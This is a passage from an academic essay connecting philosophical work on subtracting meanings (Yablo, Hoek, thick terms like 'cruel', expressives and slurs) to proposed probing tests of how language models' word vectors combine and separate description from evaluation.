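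The same construction works whenever no two expressions have exactly the same meaning. Compositionality in its basic form requires only that replacing a part with an exact synonym never changes the meaning of the whole, and this requirement can't be violated if there are no exact synonyms. In a trained language model, probably no two words have exactly the same vector, so for any list of phrases, some function will map the word vectors to the phrase vectors. The claim that a model's vectors are compositional therefore rules out almost nothing unless the function is restricted, for example to addition.

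A perfect fit isn't always evidence, even when the function must be linear. In two dimensions, one matrix turns (1, 0) into (5, −3) and (0, 1) into (2, 7), and some matrix will fit any other pair of targets, so a perfect fit to these two words is guaranteed. The first real test is a third word, (1, 1), which the matrix must turn into (7, 4). With 4,096 dimensions, a matrix can perfectly fit up to 4,096 linearly independent word vectors, even if the targets are random.

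A decomposition is therefore evidence only if researchers first fix its parts and then use them to predict cases they did not use to choose those parts. Zhang and McCoy did this when they left out certain nouns as subjects or objects and then predicted sentences with the missing combinations. Researchers who add a dictionary entry for "savings bank" whenever the phrase comes up are not making this kind of prediction.

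Travis's leaves could provide a similar test for context. Researchers could estimate one direction for surface colour and another for natural colour from sentences about apples, hair and walls. They would then give the model a passage about the stage set or the chemistry study, followed by Pia's sentence, and measure both directions at "green". Surface colour should have the higher reading for the stage set and natural colour for the chemistry study. The prediction has to cover the weights as well as the directions, because researchers who choose the weights afterwards can reproduce any vector in the plane of two independent directions. Backpack models come close to this standard, since their sense vectors are fixed and a trained network sets the weights without access to the next word. But they predict that next word, and a model could do so well without representing what Pia means by "green".

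## Philosophical arguments about subtracting one meaning from another

Most of these arguments concern how meanings combine, but in *Philosophical Investigations* Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left when we subtract the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that they raise it.

The usual answer is that I tried to raise my arm. The philosopher Stephen Yablo (2012) points out in *Explanation, Extrapolation, and Existence* that trying isn't enough, because a gust of wind could lift my arm while I tried without success. "Trying effectively" is too strong, because it already implies that the arm goes up, so the subtraction has removed nothing. Audi's *Wittgenstein's Subtraction Question* also treats the answer that an intention caused the movement as too simple.

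### Why meanings don't subtract like numbers

Robert Jaeger argued in 1973 that the question rests on a false analogy with arithmetic, as Yablo, in *Semantic Arithmetic*, explains. The two kinds of subtraction look alike:

- a − b is the number r such that r + b = a.
- A − B is the statement R such that "R and B" is equivalent to A.

Only one number added to 2 gives 5, but many different statements combine with "my arm goes up" to give "I raise my arm", so subtracting one from the other leaves no unique remainder. Jaeger thought the same was true of subtracting a fact from someone's knowledge of it.

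But this argument would also rule out subtractions that make sense. Subtracting "snow is cold" from "snow is cold and white" obviously leaves "snow is white". Yet adding "snow is cold" to either "snow is cold and white" or "snow is white if it is cold" also gives the original statement.

James Hudson proposed choosing the weakest candidate, which is always the conditional B ⊃ A ("if B, then A"), false only when B is true and A is false. This gives every subtraction an answer, but often a useless one. For example, subtracting "my arm goes up" from "I raise my arm" leaves "if my arm goes up, I raise it". Yablo objects that the conditional may also depend on what we wanted to remove. "If cherries are coloured, they are red" is true only because cherries are red, and they couldn't be red without being coloured.

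Another option is to require that R and B be logically independent, so that the truth or falsity of one doesn't settle the other. This is close to Jaeger's attempt. Suppose I say that your dog Rex barks too much, then take back the claim that Rex barks too much. Only the claim that your dog is Rex should remain. But "your dog barks too much" also meets the requirement, because you could have had a different dog, so the complaint about your dog would remain. According to Hoek's *Conversational Exculpature* (2018), Jaeger's and Lloyd Humberstone's attempts to define logical subtraction were unsuccessful or inconclusive.

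### When a remainder exists

Yablo's solution looks at what makes a statement true. A truthmaker is a fact in virtue of which a statement is true, with no unnecessary detail. For a statement A that implies B, Yablo gives these definitions:

- A adds truth to B if B ⊃ A has a truthmaker that is compatible with B.
- A adds falsity to B if B ⊃ not-A has a truthmaker that is compatible with B.
- A − B is true if A adds truth and no falsity, and false if A adds falsity and no truth. Otherwise it has no truth value.

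Without the compatibility requirement, the criterion would be trivial, because any conditional is true when its "if" part is false. B is *perfectly extricable* from A if we can evaluate A − B equally well, and on the same basis, whether B is true or false. B is *perfectly inextricable* from A if A − B has a truth value only where B is true.

| A | B | Can we evaluate A − B where B is false? |
|---|---|---|
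| The triangles are congruent | They are the same size | Yes, by comparing their shapes |
| The tomato is scarlet | It is red | No |
| I raise my arm | My arm goes up | Sometimes |

Subtracting sameness of size from congruence leaves similarity, which triangles of different sizes can have. Subtracting red from scarlet is different, because a red tomato is scarlet-if-red by being scarlet, which a green tomato can't be. It makes little sense to ask which green tomatoes fail to be scarlet *only* because they aren't red. Subtracting "my arm goes up" from "I raise my arm" is an intermediate case. If I am paralysed, more is missing than my arm going up, so the remainder is false. If I try and fail, the remainder probably has no truth value.

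According to *Content Extraction, Ontological Mootness and Nominalism*, Yablo's book *Aboutness* (2014) uses "perfect extricability" to mean extricability in every possible world. The notion of a truthmaker is the weak point, since people may disagree about which fact makes a conditional true. Morton (2014), reviewing the book, notes that it leaves its account of truthmakers unfinished. Schwarz, in *Property Subtraction*, accepts that "red minus coloured" leaves no interesting property, but doubts some arguments that extend this result to other properties.

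### Remainders that depend on the conversation

Hoek lets the conversation select the remainder. Someone who says "Rob is six foot one" doesn't usually mean that his height is exactly that. Hoek's explanation is that listeners subtract the assumption q that Rob's height is a whole number of inches. If p is the literal statement and S is the question under discussion, the remainder r is the only statement that

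- is entirely about S, so that its truth depends only on the answer to S, and
- has the same truth value as p wherever q is true.

If the question is how tall Rob is to the nearest inch, q is compatible with every answer. For each answer, we can check whether p is true when Rob's height is exactly that number of inches. The unique remainder is that Rob is six foot one to the nearest inch. But if the question is his height to the nearest half inch, q rules out some answers, such as six feet and half an inch. Nothing then determines whether the remainder is true for those answers, so the subtraction has no unique result.

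The same words can therefore leave different remainders. Hoek imagines someone saying that Amy travelled to Alexandria and back before Nut swallowed the sun. In Egyptian myth, the goddess Nut swallows the sun every evening, so the remark means Amy was back before sunset. But the sun sets about an hour later in Tripoli than in Alexandria, and the myth doesn't determine which sunset is meant. In a story set in Tripoli, the remainder probably concerns the sunset there. Hoek argues that Yablo's method can't explain this because it uses only the statement and the assumption, not the question.

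### Is "cruel" a description plus a judgment?

"Cruel", "rude" and "courageous" are thick terms, which seem to describe and evaluate at once. Thin terms such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate without much description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) distinguishes how thick terms combine description and evaluation from whether the evaluation is inherent to them.

On the separabilist view, "cruel" means something like "knowingly causes suffering", plus disapproval. *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument* (Blomberg, 2007) discusses this view in connection with the non-cognitivists Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare, who held that evaluations express attitudes or prescriptions instead of stating facts.

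"Cruel" doesn't quite mean "causes suffering" plus "bad", since a cruel act has to be bad *because of* the suffering. A dentist who drills a healthy tooth to charge for the filling knowingly causes pain and acts badly, but "greedy" or "dishonest" seems a better word than "cruel". The sum leaves out the connection between the badness and the suffering, just as the sum of "skilful", "surgeon" and "violinist" leaves out which skill the adjective describes.

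Yablo's criterion suggests that subtracting "bad" from "cruel" is like subtracting "my arm goes up" from "I raise my arm". What remains of "cruel" is false of a harmless gift, because the gift would need more than badness to be cruel. Whether a painful but justified operation would be cruel if it were bad depends on what would make it bad, and the facts about the operation may not settle this.

John McDowell's disentangling argument, from 1981, is more general. It doesn't depend on finding faults in one proposed description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sets it out using the word "chaste":

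1. If a description alone determines what "chaste" applies to, then an outsider could learn to apply the word to new cases without any grasp of the values behind it.
2. An outsider who has no grasp of those values, even in imagination, could not do this.
3. Therefore no description alone determines what "chaste" applies to.

The outsider may be an anthropologist who has a long list of acts that people call chaste or unchaste. Many different rules fit any such list, and they may give different results for the next act. McDowell draws here on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following, as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. The underlying claim, which philosophers call *shapelessness*, is that only evaluative similarities unite the things a thick term applies to.

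Hare rejected the second premise. He thought people could use "chaste" in a purely descriptive sense, for example by putting it in scare quotes. He also thought an outsider could learn this sense by noticing what old and new cases have in common. McDowell's supporters reply that what the cases have in common is itself evaluative. Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails to learn the sense, but it is no argument against Hare, because he thinks the outsider would succeed.

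Simon Blackburn accepted that there may be no common description but denied that this refutes non-cognitivism. People can react the same way to many things without being able to say what else those things have in common. For instance, the things people find funny may share no neutral description, but it doesn't follow that people are perceiving a special property of funniness.

In a 2009 paper, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka reject the first premise. They still divide a word's meaning into description and evaluation, but they leave part of the description open. In their view, "just" means roughly that something is good and has some properties, of the kind distributions have, that make any distribution with them good. The word doesn't specify these properties, so an outsider would have to make value judgments to identify them. Their analysis of "courageous" puts a further evaluation inside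 the description, since a courageous person accepts a risk of harm for the sake of something worth more than avoiding it.

On the first pattern, calling an act "cruel" could mean that it is bad and that it has some property, related to suffering, that makes any act bad. This would solve the problem of the greedy dentist. But subtracting the badness would leave only a vague description, because the evaluation determines which kinds of suffering count.

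Pekka Väyrynen argues in *The Lewd, the Rude and the Nasty* (2013) that the evaluation normally arises from how people use the word and isn't part of its meaning. Someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display may be as unwilling to say that a show is *not* lewd as to say that it is, since the denial also suggests that lewdness would be a fault. If disapproval were part of the sentence's meaning, denying the sentence should be an easy way to reject the disapproval. On this account, a neutral meaning exists even if English has no neutral word for it. That doesn't refute shapelessness, since the neutral meaning might still be hard to learn without understanding why people care about it.

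### Expressives and slurs

Some words seem easier to separate. "The damn printer is broken" and "The printer is broken" are true in the same situations, and the annoyance remains in "The damn printer isn't broken." The linguist Christopher Potts therefore gives words like "damn", which he calls expressives, a separate dimension of meaning. In his 2007 version of the theory, an interval between −1 and 1 represents how one person feels about something, and an expressive shifts or narrows it. One "damn" might change the interval from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0], and a second might narrow it to [−0.8, −0.4].

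The meaning of a sentence is then a pair (d, e), where d is the description and e is the feeling. Removing e always leaves d intact because e has no influence on d, so the difficulties about logical subtraction don't arise. McDowell denies that the description is independent of the feeling in this way for thick terms.

Hare treated slurs in a similar way, in reply to Philippa Foot. She had argued in 1958 that a description can imply an evaluation. For example, if someone causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, it follows that they are rude. Hare answered that, by the same reasoning, being from Germany would imply being a "kraut", and anyone who accepted that a person was German would have to despise them. For Hare, the slur is a neutral term plus contempt, and people who reject the contempt can say "German" instead. But preferring another word doesn't make the first one false. Foot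 gave the example of someone who hates the word "prune" and says "dried plum", even though the fruit is still a prune.

Christopher Hom's 2008 account of racial slurs challenges the idea that a slur has a neutral counterpart. In his view, a racial slur describes its targets as deserving mistreatment because of their race. Since nobody deserves this, the slur applies to no one, whereas the neutral term applies to the whole group. Replacing the slur with the neutral term would then change the sentence's meaning as well as its tone.

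Quotation is a problem for the view that a slur is a neutral term plus the speaker's contempt. A journalist who quotes a slur is talking about the word, not expressing contempt, yet the quotation may still offend. Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore concluded in 2013 that the offence comes from a social prohibition on the word, not from its meaning. If so, subtracting contempt from the meaning wouldn't remove the offence. Indirect reports are also a problem, because the contempt they convey isn't always the speaker's. If Ann says that her father refused to let her marry "that bastard Webster", the contempt is probably her father's.

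Reclaimed slurs raise another difficulty. If contempt is part of a word's fixed meaning, it should be there whoever says the word. One reply is that the word has acquired a second, friendly meaning. But people outside the group usually can't use that meaning at will, the way they can use either meaning of an ordinary ambiguous word such as "bank". Anderson and Lepore can say that members of the group are exempt from the prohibition on the word, though this alone doesn't explain the pride or affection the word may come to express.

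### What a difference vector can show

For any two vectors a and b with the same number of dimensions, exactly one vector r satisfies r + b = a. Subtracting "red" from "scarlet" therefore gives a vector, just as subtracting "same size" from "congruent" does, and adding "red" back gives "scarlet". The existence of a difference vector is not evidence that one meaning can be separated from the other.

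Yablo's examples suggest a more useful test, applying the difference to things that lack the subtracted concept. If "congruent" minus "same size" stands for similarity, its direction should distinguish similar from dissimilar triangles of different sizes. The direction for "scarlet" minus "red" can't be checked this way on green things, because there is no correct answer about which of them have the remainder. The direction might track brightness, but brightness isn't the remainder, because a bright red need not be scarlet.

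Cancelling a claim also differs from denying it. Lawlikeness is what remains of being a law of nature when we leave open whether the statement is true. Denying that the statement is true would instead give "a law, but not true", which is a contradiction. Subtracting too much of a "bad" direction from a word's vector makes the word positive, which is closer to a denial. Projecting the direction out sets the word's component along it to zero, which could mean either that an act is neither good nor bad or that the vector leaves the matter open. Only the second is a cancellation.

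McDowell's argument can also serve as a test, because a genuine descriptive remainder of "cruel" should predict which new acts people call cruel:

1. Collect descriptions of acts that avoid evaluative words, and have people judge whether each act is cruel.
2. Erase evaluation from a model's vectors for these descriptions.
3. Train a probe for "cruel" on some kinds of act, such as the treatment of animals.
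4. Test it on other kinds, such as prison sentences or practical jokes, and compare the result with a probe trained on the original vectors.

The new cases have to differ in kind from familiar ones, or the probe could succeed by detecting similarities between them. When Webson and colleagues separated denotation from connotation, they compared known words and didn't test predictions about new cases.

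Success would fit Hare's view but wouldn't establish it, because linear erasure can leave evaluative information that a more complex probe could use. The model also differs from McDowell's outsider in that it learned from text by people who share the values behind "cruel". Its vectors may group cruel acts together because those people judged them alike, even if the acts have no descriptive similarity that an outsider could notice.

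The probe for "cruel" might fail because erasing evaluation also damaged the description, since the directions for evaluation and suffering probably overlap. Researchers could check this by training another probe on the same vectors to detect whether an act causes pain. If that probe still worked on new kinds of act but the one for "cruel" did not, that would be evidence against a purely descriptive remainder. It would not decide between McDowell and his other critics, because Blackburn can accept that no description unites cruel acts, and Elstein and Hurka expect the outsider to fail.
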